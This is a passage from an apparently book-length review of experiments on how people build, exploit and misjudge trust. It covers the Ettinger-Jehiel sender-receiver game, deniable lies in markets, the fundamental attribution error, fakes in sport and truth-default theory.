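In 28 per cent of cases, human senders told four truths and then lied, twice as often as in the equilibrium. This tactic earned them an average of 361 points over the first five periods, against 292 for senders who lied sooner. The average of 292 is well above the calculated 236, probably because many receivers who had caught a lie kept trying to guess the sender's next move when answering 0.5 would have been better.

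In 212 of the main version's 500 pairings, the receiver reached the fifth period without having seen a lie. The sender was a program in about 100 of these pairings and a human in the rest. Almost every human who had told the truth for that long lied in the fifth period, so the chance of a lie was a little over one half. Yet the receivers' average doubt was about 0.29, nearly the same as in the fourth period.

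Of these receivers, 57 per cent grew more trusting through the fifth period. Another 24 per cent did so for four periods and then turned cautious. The cautious receivers could expect 695 points over the five periods and the trusting ones 615, almost exactly the calculated difference.

The receivers over-trusted senders only at the key moment. In the other periods they doubted senders with clean records more than the senders' behaviour warranted, and even after fifteen or eighteen truths their average doubt never fell below 0.06.

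In another version of the experiment, Ettinger and Jehiel asked receivers in every period to estimate the likelihood that they were facing a program. The trusting receivers gave a truth in the fifth period no more weight than a truth in the fourth. The cautious ones hardly changed their estimates after a fourth truth but became much more confident that they were facing a program after a fifth. The cautious receivers were right, because only the fifth period gave a planner a reason to behave differently from a program.

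### Changing the rules

Ettinger and Jehiel varied the game to see whether behaviour would move as the equilibrium does.

| Version | Told four truths, then lied | Same, in the equilibrium | Receivers who turned cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 28% | 14% | 24% |
| Programs are one sender in ten | 25% | 7.5% | 25% |
| Fifth period counts ten times | 19% | 18% | 30% |
| Receivers know senders' payoffs | 19% | 14% | 25% |
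| Game ends after the fifth period | 5% | 14% | 18% |
| Senders may lie as often as they like | 28% | 14% | 24% |

With fewer honest programs, a good record should be worth less to a rational deceiver because receivers start out more suspicious, but senders barely reacted. When the fifth period carried more weight, senders should have used the tactic more often. They used it less, although the resulting 19 per cent happens to match the equilibrium figure. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that the larger weight drew receivers' attention to the fifth period and that some senders anticipated this.

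The version that ended after five periods fits neither theory. Ettinger and Jehiel's own model still predicts that about a quarter of senders would use the tactic, but only 5 per cent did. That is close to the roughly 3 per cent expected if senders had decided by coin toss, so they seem to have lied at random. Receivers were also more suspicious from the start. Ettinger and Jehiel say they cannot explain this, though they suspect that people reason differently in a simpler game.

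The version with known payoffs matters most for judging whether the receivers over-trusted. In the main version, a receiver might reasonably have thought that senders had no particular reason to lie in the fifth period. Receivers could no longer reasonably think this once the experimenters had read the payoffs aloud to everyone, yet 40 per cent of those who had seen no lie still grew more trusting through the fifth period. In the first two rounds, each a full game with a new partner, waiting until the fifth period to lie earned senders 375 and 386 points, compared with 298 and 257 for lying earlier. The advantage disappeared from the third round on.

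Receivers seem to have learned mainly from being deceived. In the last two rounds of the main version, 30 per cent of those who had already met a sender using the tactic turned cautious in the fifth period, compared with 3 per cent of those who had not. In the version with known payoffs, the figures were 60 and 17 per cent. The computer assigned partners at random, so meeting such a sender probably caused the difference, though the groups were small. In the main version, 56 per cent of receivers were trusting in the fifth round, the same share as in the first two.

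### How much the experiment can support

Ettinger and Jehiel explain their results by supposing that a quarter of the players are fully rational and that the rest ignore how behaviour depends on the history of the game. If that quarter plan the tactic and one in 32 of the others produce it by accident, 27 per cent of senders will use it, close to the observed 28. This agreement does not test the model, because they chose the share to fit the senders. With the same share, the model also roughly matches the proportion of cautious receivers and the gap in their earnings, which is more impressive.

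The sorting of receivers is somewhat loose, since 19 per cent fitted neither pattern and the rule allowed one small rise in doubt before the fifth period. A second method, which allowed for random errors, classed 58 per cent as assuming stationarity. When it also included a sceptical group, who always expected a lie half the time, it classed 55 per cent as assuming stationarity, 30 per cent as rational and 15 per cent as sceptical.

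Another possible explanation is that receivers overlooked the extra weight of the fifth period while senders noticed it, which would also have made receivers steadily more trusting. If senders had overlooked it too, they would have used the tactic less often than in the equilibrium, but they used it more. The results fit poorly with the theory that people reason a fixed number of steps ahead of their opponents. Under that theory, some receivers would expect the lie and raise their doubt to about 0.8, and some senders would anticipate this and stay truthful through the fifth period, but hardly anyone did either.

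The experimenters also told receivers the average lie rate but not when lies tended to occur, which makes the mistake easy. People outside the laboratory may also hear how a particular fraud unfolded. Participants earned about €15 on average for around an hour and a half. Someone with a fortune at risk might think harder about the fifth message, though a deceiver would also have more reason to think hard.

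Marking the key period in advance probably warned receivers, which makes their failure more striking, since in ordinary life people may not recognize a key moment until it has passed. But it probably also showed every sender when to lie, which may have made the tactic more common than it would be if senders had to find the moment themselves.

Ettinger and Jehiel note that earlier experiments on reputation found behaviour fairly close to the sequential equilibrium. Those experiments used games such as the chain-store game, in which the store wants its rivals to believe indefinitely that it always fights. A sender in the Paris game wants to seem honest only until the fifth period. So even if the sequential equilibrium predicts behaviour well in the first kind of game, it may not in the second.

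### Lies that leave the record clean

Receivers in Paris always found out whether the last message was true, but Tergiman and Villeval (2021), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, used a game in which some lies can never be discovered. A project manager privately sees three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star, and announces how many stars there are. An investor then decides whether to invest 100 tokens. The computer turns over one of the three cards. If that card has a star, an investment pays 300 tokens, and if it is blank, the investment pays 30. The manager earns 230 tokens if the investor invests and 30 otherwise, whatever the card shows.

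A manager who announces three stars risks exposure, because any blank card proves the announcement false, while announcing two carries no risk because either a star or a blank is consistent with it. The experimenters compared pairs who stayed together for 27 periods with pairs who changed every period. The table shows how often managers who lied at least once told each lie, as a share of their opportunities to tell it.

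| Lie | Chance of exposure | Changing partners | Fixed partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stars when there are none | 100% | 27.9% | 1.4% |
| Three stars when there is one | 67% | 30.7% | 2.5% |
| Three stars when there are two | 33% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| A lie that no card can expose | 0% | 52.1% | 46.7% |

Having a reputation to protect nearly eliminated the riskiest lies, but it had no clear effect on the deniable ones. With a fixed partner, 47.4 per cent of managers told the truth when they had three stars and told only deniable lies otherwise. When partners changed, 8.6 per cent did. Managers who did this in fixed pairs earned 202.6 tokens on average, compared with 172.1 for the others.

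Investors severely punished senders they caught lying. In fixed pairs, they invested only 16 per cent of the time immediately after catching a lie, compared with 63 per cent after a blank card that didn't prove a lie. Refusing to invest cost them money on average, because half of all cards have stars and investing blindly returns an average of 165 tokens, compared with 100 for keeping the endowment.

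Investors made much less use of evidence that builds up slowly. Honest managers would have announced two stars 37.5 per cent of the time, but managers in fixed pairs did so 53.5 per cent of the time. An investor could have become suspicious by counting, but Tergiman and Villeval found little sign that investment depended on how far a manager's announcements departed from the expected frequencies. Investors did become less willing to act on two-star announcements as the game went on, so they may have had a vague suspicion. Still, managers could profit by lying regularly while keeping a record free of proven lies.

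An honesty oath does not entirely remove this tactic. Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2026), in *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge*, found that an oath greatly increased truth-telling in a communication game. Participants who broke the oath avoided blatant, detectable lies and were ambiguous instead.

### Habits of belief and rare occasions

A receiver may keep believing a sender out of habit, without working out any probabilities. Ioannidis (2024), in *Habitual communication*, had pairs play 60 rounds of a game in which the sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and sends a message about it. The receiver tries to match the number, while the sender wants the receiver's answer to be too high by a certain amount. In the first 30 rounds, this amount was about 0.2 for some pairs, whose interests nearly coincided, and about 2 for others, whose interests conflicted. It then changed to about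 1, either in all of the last 30 rounds or in 10 of them scattered among rounds with the original amount.

When the new situation filled all the later rounds, people adapted quickly and their earlier experience made no difference. When it came up in only 10 rounds, pairs who were used to common interests communicated more informatively in it than pairs who were used to conflict, and the difference persisted. The pairs used to common interests also communicated more than the most informative equilibrium allows, while the other pairs communicated less. Some participants had not noticed the change, and others had noticed but chose to keep their strategy. Those who carried on as before decided faster and scored lower on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures the tendency to check an intuitive answer.

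Key moments are rare, so this result suggests that habits of trust will be strongest when trust is most dangerous. But the evidence is indirect, because Ioannidis measured how closely receivers' answers followed the true numbers, which depends on the sender's honesty as well as the receiver's belief. Senders used to common interests may have stayed honest, in which case their receivers were right to believe them. The stakes were also no higher in the rare rounds. Belot and van de Ven found no such persistence in an earlier experiment, but it lasted only 12 to 14 rounds, which Ioannidis thinks may be too short for a habit to form.

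### When people distrust a steady record

Repeated dealings do not always produce trust that a deceiver could exploit. In *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, Wilson and Vespa (2020) let senders and receivers form lasting relationships that could have sustained honesty. Most of what the researchers saw looked more like meaningless babble, which they attributed to the partners' failure to coordinate on how to divide the gains from sharing information.

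Even a perfectly consistent record can arouse suspicion. In an experiment reported in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026), an adviser repeatedly draws balls from a pot that is either mostly blue or mostly red and tells a guesser which colour to choose. The pot stays the same throughout. Some advisers want the guesser to be right, and others earn money only if the guesser picks a particular colour, which is equally likely to be blue or red.

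A guesser with no other information should always follow the advice, because an unbiased adviser's advice points to the more likely colour and a biased adviser's is worthless but does no harm on average. Guessers followed it only about 75 per cent of the time. They were less likely to follow an adviser who had just switched to recommending a different colour, or who had recommended the same colour for many periods. Where half of the human advisers were unbiased, each further repetition reduced the odds of compliance by about 23 per cent. This effect disappeared when guessers knew that every adviser was unbiased.

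These guessers became warier as the record lengthened, while most receivers in Paris became more trusting. One likely reason is that the Paris receivers learned after each message that it had been true, whereas Kamijo and colleagues revealed the results only at the end. A guesser who had heard "red" eight times therefore knew that the adviser had been consistent, but not whether the adviser had been accurate. The guessers also knew what a biased adviser would want. Telling the Paris receivers about the senders' motives seems to have helped them learn too, though only after some of them had been deceived.

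In *Looking into Crystal Balls* (2023), Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani studied forecasters who wanted to appear well informed. Evaluators overreacted to whether a forecast came true and behaved as though accuracy were the same as truthfulness. In that game, this error gave forecasters less reason to misreport what they knew, but it would help a sender who plans a single large lie.

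## Experiments on what people expect others to do next

The receivers who over-trusted truthful senders in the Paris game may have been making the fundamental attribution error, attributing the senders' truthfulness to their character when the situation explained it. Psychologists have measured how strongly people expect others to stay the same, and sports scientists have measured how much this expectation helps people when a pattern holds and hurts them when it breaks.

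In a classic 1967 experiment described in Simply Psychology's *Fundamental Attribution Error*, Jones and Harris had participants read a speech about Fidel Castro and rate the speaker's true attitude toward him. Some participants believed the speaker had chosen which side to take, and others believed something like a coin toss had decided it. Even the second group thought that speakers who defended Castro liked him more than speakers who attacked him. But a coin toss is as likely to give the pro-Castro side to an opponent as to an admirer, so the side taken had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have changed their opinion of the speaker's attitude.

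The error also affects predictions about friends. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, two thirds of participants were willing to give a pleasant middle-aged man what they believed were severe electric shocks, well after he had begged them to stop and fallen silent. Nisbett (2017) writes in *Fundamental Attribution Error* that he has probably never convinced any student that their best friend might have done the same. The students have known their friends for years, but have hardly ever seen them in a situation like Milgram's.

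### How consistent people are

Suppose Carlos behaves more honestly than Bill in one situation. According to Nisbett, who studied such judgments with Ziva Kunda in the 1980s, people think there is an 80 per cent chance that Carlos will also be more honest than Bill in a different situation. The true figure is about 55 to 57 per cent. People believe that honesty in one situation correlates with honesty in another at around 0.8, but the measured correlation is 0.2 or less.

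The percentages and the correlations describe the same gap. If behaviour in each situation follows a normal distribution and the correlation is r, the chance that the same person comes out ahead twice is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of 0.2 gives 56 per cent and one of 0.8 gives 80 per cent.

A longer record helps, but less than one might expect. The table shows the results for an observer who has seen both men in twenty different situations, assuming that behavior in any two situations correlates at 0.2.

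| Evidence | What the observer predicts | Correlation | Chance that the same man comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One situation | One new situation | 0.20 | 56% |
| Average of 20 situations | One new situation | 0.41 | 63% |
| Average of 20 situations | Average of 20 new situations | 0.83 | 81% |

The middle figure never rises above 65 per cent, however many situations the observer adds. People's estimate of 80 per cent would be about right for comparing long-run averages, but it is much too high for a single new occasion. The observers in Ettinger and Jehiel's model make a similar mistake.

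People judge abilities much better. The player who scores more points in one basketball game has about a 67 per cent chance of doing so in another, and people's estimates are about the same. Nisbett's explanation is that fans see many players in the same fixed situation, with a score for each, whereas someone might see Carlos in one test of honesty and Bill in another, months apart. Ten loans of £20 resemble the basketball games, so the colleague may have had quite a good idea of how the borrower would treat an eleventh, but the request for £2,000 created a new situation.

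These correlations measure differences between people, so they can be low even when almost everyone behaves well. If 99 people in 100 return lost wallets, a prediction that the next finder will return one will usually be right, and knowing whether that person returned a wallet before adds little. Overestimating consistency therefore leads people to trust someone with a good record too much, and someone with a bad record too little, compared with a stranger, but it doesn't necessarily lead them to trust people in general too much.

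Other researchers have defended people's judgment. *Explaining perceived cross-situational consistency* (Semin and Krahé, 1988) discusses a 1986 study in which Epstein and Teraspulsky asked people how closely 21 pairs of behaviours went together, such as keeping a neat desk and taking thorough notes. Earlier research had measured the real correlations, which ran from about zero to 0.73. The average estimates followed them closely, with a correlation of 0.96 for conscientious behaviour, 0.82 for friendliness and 0.57 for extraversion.

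Semin and Krahé suspected that the participants had relied on the meanings of words, so they asked 60 students to rate only how similar in meaning the two descriptions in each pair were. These ratings followed the real correlations almost as well, at 0.86, 0.68 and 0.61, so people may be able to tell which behaviours go together without drawing on experience of how people act.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because someone who overestimates every correlation by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. Epstein and Teraspulsky's participants knew which behaviours go together most, but they could still have overestimated how strongly all of them go together.

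### Confidence about people one knows

People can be overconfident in predicting what others will do even when they know them well. In five studies reported in *The overconfidence effect in social prediction* (Dunning, Griffin and colleagues, 1990), participants predicted which of two ways a particular person would respond to a situation and stated how likely they were to be right. The situations included hypothetical dilemmas, situations staged in the laboratory, and situations from everyday life. Some participants made predictions about a student they had just met and interviewed, and others about their roommates (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, *Overconfidence*, 2016). Both groups were right less often than they expected.

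Participants may not have meant the percentages literally, so the fifth study had them choose between betting on their prediction and betting on a simple chance event. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of a prediction should prefer betting on it to any gamble with less than an 80 per cent chance of winning. Participants' choices suggested that the percentages they stated did reflect their confidence.

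*The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* puts participants' overconfidence in this research and a companion project at 10 to 15 per cent, across more than 10,000 predictions about their own and other people's behaviour. With a gap of that size, people who are 80 per cent sure on average are right about 65 to 70 per cent of the time. Swann and Gill point out that participants were still more accurate when they were more confident, though the relation was modest.

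People were most overconfident when they were very sure and when their prediction went against the base rate. If 85 per cent of students would return an overpayment from a shop, a participant who predicts that her roommate would keep the money needs very good evidence about the roommate to be right even half the time. Dunning and colleagues found that people did not allow for this when judging how confident to be.

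This finding is as much a reason to avoid hasty suspicion as to avoid trust, because a prediction that a reliable person is about to cheat usually goes against the base rate too. But the base rate has to come from comparable occasions. Otherwise, an observer may feel that both the record and the base rate support a prediction when neither supports it very strongly.

### Consistency within a kind of situation

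Behaviour that correlates weakly across situations can still follow a stable pattern. In 1994, Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright reported on children at a summer camp. Observers had watched for weeks how the children behaved when other children teased them or when adults praised, warned or punished them. Two children could be equally aggressive on average but differ reliably in when they were aggressive. One might lash out when teased but accept an adult's warning, while the other did the reverse. Psychologists call these if-then patterns because if a particular situation arises, then the person tends to respond in a particular way.

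People can therefore be quite predictable to an observer who has seen them in the relevant kind of situation. The planners in the Paris game also followed an if-then pattern, telling the truth when a message counted once and lying when it counted five times, but a receiver could not have learned the second half of this pattern from the first four messages.

People tend to see others in the same surroundings, which hides how little they know about how those people behave elsewhere. Lee Ross and Nisbett, quoted on Downes.ca, observe that clergymen and criminals rarely face the same challenges. Clergymen's circumstances keep them acting like clergymen, and observers attribute that consistency to character. Even a long-serving clergyman has no record of honesty with parish money if he has never handled the parish accounts.

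However, people do not weigh all evidence about character equally. Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer argued in 1979 that people expect an honest person to behave honestly almost everywhere, but expect a dishonest person to behave honestly whenever it suits them. One dishonest act should then count for more than many honest ones. As an invented example, suppose an honest cashier steals on one day in a thousand and a dishonest one on one day in ten. A theft multiplies the odds that the cashier is dishonest by 100. An honest day multiplies the odds that the cashier is honest by only 0.999/0.9, or 1.11, so it takes about 44 honest days to offset one theft.

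This asymmetry helps explain why the investors in Tergiman and Villeval's experiment reacted so severely to a proven lie. It protects observers after the first departure from honesty, and would protect them earlier if they also applied it to clean records. Anyone who believes that dishonest people often behave honestly should draw only weak conclusions from honest behaviour. Yet Nisbett reports that people grow confident about someone's honesty after seeing a single honest act, so they seem to apply the asymmetry only when they judge dishonest acts such as theft.

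### When a good name outweighs results

The evidence so far concerns what people expect of others before seeing the outcome. *Perceptions of moral character modulate the neural systems of reward* (Delgado, Frank and Phelps, 2005) tested whether people still believe a good reputation after seeing results that contradict it. Participants read life stories of three fictional partners, one admirable, one neutral and one morally suspect, and then played 24 rounds with each. In every round, a participant could keep a dollar or pass it to the partner, who would receive three dollars and either return half or keep everything.

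A computer made all three partners share exactly half the time. Participants who passed on the dollar therefore got back 75 cents on average, a loss whichever partner they trusted. They still trusted the admirable partner more throughout. ScienceBlog's *Perceptions of morality influence economic decisions, brain responses to rewards* (2005) adds that the experimenters had warned participants that the partners might not behave as described. By the end, participants correctly reported that all three shared at about the same rate, but they still favoured the admirable one.

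The researchers also scanned participants' brains. In *Social and Emotional Influences on Decision Making and the Brain*, Delgado and Dilmore (2008) use an experiment on monkeys to explain the learning process involved. Some dopamine-releasing brain cells fire when a monkey unexpectedly receives juice. Once the monkey has learned that a light comes before the juice, the cells fire at the light instead, and they fall quiet if the juice then fails to arrive. Their activity thus tracks the difference between what the monkey expected and what it got, information it needs to correct its expectations.

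In people, a region called the caudate nucleus receives such signals and normally responds differently to good and bad results. In the trust game, this difference was clear for the neutral partner, weak for the suspect one and absent for the admirable one. Delgado and colleagues suggest that beliefs about a partner's character reduce the brain's reliance on feedback. But the participants had learned the sharing rates well enough to report them, so the feedback did have some effect, even though this knowledge did not change their choices.

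Reputations seem to work differently when people form them from their own experience. Delgado and Dilmore contrast their result with an experiment by King-Casas and colleagues, in which pairs exchanged money over many rounds and players learned from their partner's generosity whether to trust them. A deceiver may therefore gain more from a glowing reference than from a few good deeds, because the reference can also make later disappointments matter less. Neither experiment included a partner who behaved well for a long time and then stopped.

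### Streaks and changes

Caruso, Waytz and Epley (2010) conclude in *The intentional mind and the hot hand* that people may be more inclined to expect a run of similar acts to continue when the acts seem deliberate. The paper is about the belief that a basketball player who has just scored several times is likely to score again. Many people make the opposite mistake with a roulette wheel and think that a run of reds makes black more likely. On this account, people treat the two streaks differently because only the player intends the outcome.

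The Psychonomic Society's *Waking sleeping numbers with your hot hand*, however, describes research in which people judged sequences of human performance much as they judged chance, although a belief in the hot hand should make the two judgments differ. The belief also has some basis in fact. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports an analysis that found professional players shot about 1 per cent better than expected during a streak. The players acted as though the effect were much larger, taking longer shots and guarding "hot" opponents more closely.

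Seeing intention behind a streak can mislead observers when the person is acting strategically. A player on a streak has every reason to keep scoring, but a borrower who repays deliberately may have decided in advance when to stop.

Cade Massey and George Wu found in 2005 that people tended to be too slow to recognise a change where changes were common, and too quick where they were rare. Their participants watched a series of red and blue balls and judged whether the process producing them had switched from favouring red to favouring blue. The participants knew how often switches happened and how strongly each process favoured its colour, but they gave this information too little weight and reacted mainly to the balls they saw.

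If there is a 2 per cent chance that the process has switched before the first draw, and a switch makes a blue ball 1.5 times as likely, drawing a blue ball raises the probability of a switch to only 3 per cent. If the chance of a switch is 20 per cent and a switch makes blue nine times as likely, one blue ball raises the probability to 69 per cent. Someone who says 30 per cent in both cases overreacts in the first and underreacts in the second. Massey and Wu found that overreaction was most common in stable settings with weak signals, and underreaction in unstable settings with strong ones.

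People watching a steady partner for faint signs of trouble may therefore raise too many alarms. This does not contradict the Paris results, because senders there gave no sign before the fifth message. Observers cannot react in time to a change that first appears in the harmful act itself.

### The gain when a habit holds and the cost when it breaks

Relying on someone's habits to predict what they will do can be sensible, even though it sometimes misleads. To measure how much it helps and how much it misleads, researchers must compare how well people predict the same acts with and without a habit to go on. *What Are They Up To?* (Chambon, Domenech and colleagues, 2011) did this with films of a hand moving three blocks, one after another, to build one of three shapes. Each film stopped partway through the last movement, and 30 participants had to say whether the hand was lifting, turning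 or carrying the block.

In the first session, all three shapes were equally common. In the second, films that showed almost the whole movement featured one shape more often than the others, which gave participants a pattern to learn. These films were mixed with test films that stopped earlier, in which the three shapes remained equally common. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the test films in each session.

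| How much of the last movement participants saw | Usual shape, before and after learning the habit | Other shapes, before and after learning the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 48.3% → 65.0% | 50.0% → 40.8% |
| Somewhat more | 70.0% → 77.5% | 68.7% → 61.6% |
| Most | 96.6% → 98.7% | 97.0% → 93.3% |

When participants had the least information, their accuracy rose by about 17 percentage points if the habit held and fell by about 9 if it broke. Each shape made up a third of the test films, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. If the usual shape had appeared 55 per cent of the time, as the favoured movement did in a companion experiment, relying on the habit would have raised overall accuracy from about 49 to 54 per cent.

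That calculation assumes every film matters equally. If the exceptions mattered more than about 2.2 times as much as the other films, the losses would outweigh the gains even at 55 per cent. A strategic agent can cause this by saving its exceptions for key moments. Observers who rely on the habit can then predict more acts correctly and still end up worse off.

The habit had the most influence when participants could see very little. It also had more influence when they had to work out the goal of a whole series of movements than when they only had to identify a single movement. In the simpler task, breaking the habit impaired performance too little to distinguish the effect from chance. In two further experiments, participants watched a pair of players who could cooperate or not, and Chambon and colleagues again found that participants relied heavily on prior expectations. Before any training,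 participants were quicker to recognise a player who returned like for like, so they seem to have already expected people to play that way.

A 2014 study by David Mann and colleagues found the same effect in skilled handball goalkeepers, who predicted the direction of penalty throws. Some of them had practised against throwers who strongly preferred one direction. These goalkeepers afterwards predicted better when the throwers kept to their preference and worse when they did not.

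Florian Loffing and colleagues reported in 2015 that as few as four earlier actions can bias what people expect next. They showed people films of volleyball attacks that stopped before the attacker touched the ball, and asked whether a hard smash or a soft lob was coming. The fifth attack in each set was always the same footage, while the four before it were all smashes, all lobs or alternating. Skilled players were slower and less accurate when the fifth attack broke the pattern. Novices showed this effect only when the researchers made the task easier, perhaps because the harder version kept them too busy following the movement to use the sequence.

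Baseball batters also rely on the sequence of earlier pitches. In *Maximising Grip on Deception and Disguise*, Ramsey, Dicks and colleagues (2022) describe Rob Gray's finding that batters swung more accurately at a fast pitch after three fast pitches than after three slow ones. That difference combines the improvement when a pattern continues and the loss of accuracy when it breaks. Ramsey and colleagues note that a pitcher who sees a batter adjusting to fast pitches can throw a slow one to make him swing too early.

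Skill helps people find patterns. In one karate study, an opponent repeated the same attack every fourth action. Expert athletes detected this pattern better than intermediate ones and responded earlier and more accurately. This ability helps against a careless opponent, but a deceptive one can exploit it. In a study of football, skilled players were more likely to fall for a stepover, a feint in which the attacker moves a foot around the ball, when the feint pointed in the direction the attacker most often went.

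### An opponent who repeats a sequence and then switches

In these studies the researchers decided in advance which patterns would break, and little depended on any one answer. Terada and Yamada (2017), in *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features*, came closer to the situation of the borrower's colleague. They had 85 students play a coin game for a reward that depended on their score. In each round, each player showed heads or tails. One player won if the coins matched, and the other won if they differed. Each game had six rounds, and the sixth counted twenty times as much as any other.

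The opponent was a program that followed a simple sequence to the end in each of the first three games, such as all heads or alternating heads and tails. In every game from the fourth on, it followed a sequence for five rounds and broke it in the sixth. Some students believed they were playing a person, whom they saw on video. Others saw a bear-like robot, a humanoid robot called NAO or a laptop.

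Nearly all the students lost the sixth round of the fourth game, whichever opponent they saw. In an earlier survey, students from the same university had rated the person as less predictable than the machines and more likely to have a mind. So believing that an opponent could think and change its behavior did not lead students to expect the first break in the pattern.

Whether they over-trusted the pattern is less clear. Unlike the Paris receivers, these students had already seen three key moments, and the opponent had kept to its sequence each time. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate, gives a 4 in 5 chance that it would do so again. At those odds, following the pattern in the sixth round would earn 12 points on average, compared with zero for choosing at random. But the rule assumes that the underlying probability stays constant, and an opponent that had lost 20 points in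 each of three games had good reason to change its play. The students therefore had reason to expect another win, but not to be certain of it.

After the first departure, students in every group won more than half of the remaining sixth rounds, but those who believed they faced a person won significantly fewer. Terada and Yamada conclude that students playing against machines treated the new behaviour as another fixed rule and exploited it, while those who thought they faced a person expected further tricks and made their own choices less predictable. This caution lost them points only because the "person" was also following a fixed rule. Against a real opponent trying to outguess them, choosing at random would have been the only strategy that nobody could exploit.

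### Why skilled players see too many fakes

A fake in sport is a small departure from a pattern, in which an athlete begins a familiar movement but does not complete it. *How to Trick Your Opponent* (Güldenpenning, Kunde and Weigelt, 2017) reviewed 24 studies with 1,166 participants. Of the 21 that compared fakes or disguised actions with ordinary ones, 17 found that people predicted the deceptive ones less well. Experts usually predicted better than novices, but in most studies they also did worse on deceptive actions than on ordinary ones.

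People may also fail to notice when their judgment gets worse. In a study of rugby players and novices, both groups were more confident about deceptive movements than about honest ones, although the novices predicted them less accurately. Players often exaggerate the movement they are pretending to make, so a fake movement can look more convincing than a genuine one.

Some skilled athletes err in the other direction. In one study in the review, 25 handball goalkeepers, 50 outfield players and 50 novices judged whether films of penalties showed a real throw or a fake. The two skilled groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the novices, but the goalkeepers leaned towards answering "fake". In a study of French boxing, also cited in the review, more skilled boxers gave more false alarms in response to fakes than less skilled boxers.

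A likely reason is that a goalkeeper's two possible mistakes have different costs. One who falls for a fake has already moved and leaves much of the goal open. One who wrongly suspects a fake reacts late but may still reach the ball. Let p be the probability of a fake, M the cost of falling for one and A the cost of suspecting one wrongly. The goalkeeper should treat the throw as a fake when

p × M > (1 − p) × A

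If falling for a fake is twice as bad as wrongly suspecting one, the goalkeeper should treat a move as a fake whenever the probability that it is one exceeds one third. The goalkeeper will then mistake some genuine moves for fakes, and will be right to accept those errors. In the laboratory, where both errors are equally bad, the same policy looks like a bias.

How often opponents use fakes also matters. Experimenters typically show equal numbers of deceptive and ordinary actions, but in one study where football players could choose, they used deception in only 14 per cent of penalties. Ramsey and colleagues infer that part of the skill lies in choosing when to deceive. If goalkeepers in the laboratory were simply expecting fakes to be about this rare, they would answer "fake" too seldom, so the difference in consequences better explains their suspicion.

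Practice can improve detection as well as shift the balance between missing fakes and mistaking genuine actions for fakes. After seven 20-minute sessions of perceptual training, 14 youth and elite handball goalkeepers predicted both fakes and ordinary throws more accurately. Two other groups of 14, one that watched placebo videos and one that had no training, did not improve.

### From split-second prediction to judgments of trust

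In sport, researchers can change what happens before an act while keeping the act the same, as Loffing and colleagues did with the fifth volleyball attack. If observers make different predictions from identical footage, the preceding pattern must have caused the difference. Researchers can rarely isolate the effect of a person's record on trust this cleanly, because people with different records usually differ in other ways too.

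But a goalkeeper has only a fraction of a second to decide, whereas the colleague who lent £2,000 could have taken a week to ask what the money was for, or what the borrower stood to gain by leaving. Fast judgments show how strongly a pattern affects expectations when people have no time for such questions, but not how much of the effect would remain after reflection. The trust game suggests that some of it might, since Delgado's participants kept favouring the admirable partner after they had worked out that all three behaved alike.

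Body movements also reveal more than a loan request does. Raffan, Mann and Savelsbergh (2024), in *Expertise and Deceptive Movements in Sport*, describe an experiment in which actors lifted a 4-kilogram box and tried to make it look heavier. Observers saw only points of light on the actors' joints but could still tell the pretence from real lifting very well, because the movement carried traces of the true weight. A borrower who intends to default can make his tenth repayment exactly as an honest borrower would. Success in spotting fakes in sport is therefore weak evidence that people could spot a planned default from a financial record.

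Raffan and colleagues note that athletes typically expect opponents to try to deceive them, while people in conversation expect to hear the truth. Goalkeepers also get immediate feedback on many attempts, so they can learn how suspicious to be. A lender may meet one serious deceiver in a lifetime, and if he refuses the loan, he will probably never find out whether he was right.

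## Experiments on detecting lies

People in ordinary conversation seldom ask themselves whether they are hearing the truth. The communication researcher Timothy Levine based truth-default theory on this observation and presented the theory in a 2014 article. Targow (2020) reprinted the article in full in *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief*, part of a Californian murder appeal, and argued that jurors who had heard no defence opening statement lacked the context they needed to doubt a prosecution witness.

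### Believing without deciding to

According to Levine, listeners normally believe a statement because the possibility of deception never comes to mind, not because they have weighed it and found it credible. They can become suspicious if there is a strong enough trigger, such as an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself or the known facts, or a warning from someone else. They then look for evidence, and if they find strong evidence of deception, they conclude that the statement was a lie. Otherwise, they may stay suspicious for a while but eventually go back to believing.

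Truth bias is a broader idea than over-trust in past regularity. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine measures it as the share of all messages that people judge honest, and credits the term to Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks, who used it in 1986. A high share is not necessarily a mistake. If nine in ten messages are true, a listener who believes eight in ten counts as truth-biased on this measure but is, if anything, too suspicious.

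David Clare and Levine tested whether people think about honesty unprompted. They showed participants true and false statements, some plausible and some not, and had them write down what they were thinking. The article in Targow's brief reports that fewer than 5 per cent of those who had not yet been asked about honesty mentioned it. Levine's favourite illustration, given in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), comes from psychology laboratories, where research assistants often pose as fellow participants. The real participants almost never suspect them.

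Levine considers passive belief useful because most messages are honest and people could hardly communicate if they had to check everything they heard. In a representative survey of 1,000 Americans, the most common number of lies reported for the past 24 hours was zero, and a few prolific liars told most of the lies. The true numbers may be higher because respondents were reporting on their own honesty, but surveys in Britain and the Netherlands found the same lopsided pattern.

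This argument supports trusting everyday messages more than it supports trusting a message at a key moment. Levine himself limits it to settings where most messages are honest and being fooled does little harm. The borrower's request for £2,000 falls outside those limits because being fooled would do more than a little harm.

Clare (2014), in *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment*, proposed that people may start judging honesty when the outcome matters to them. But thinking about deception is not enough to detect it at the right time. The receivers in the Paris game stated their doubt about every message, yet still over-trusted senders in the fifth period.

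### Slightly better than a coin toss

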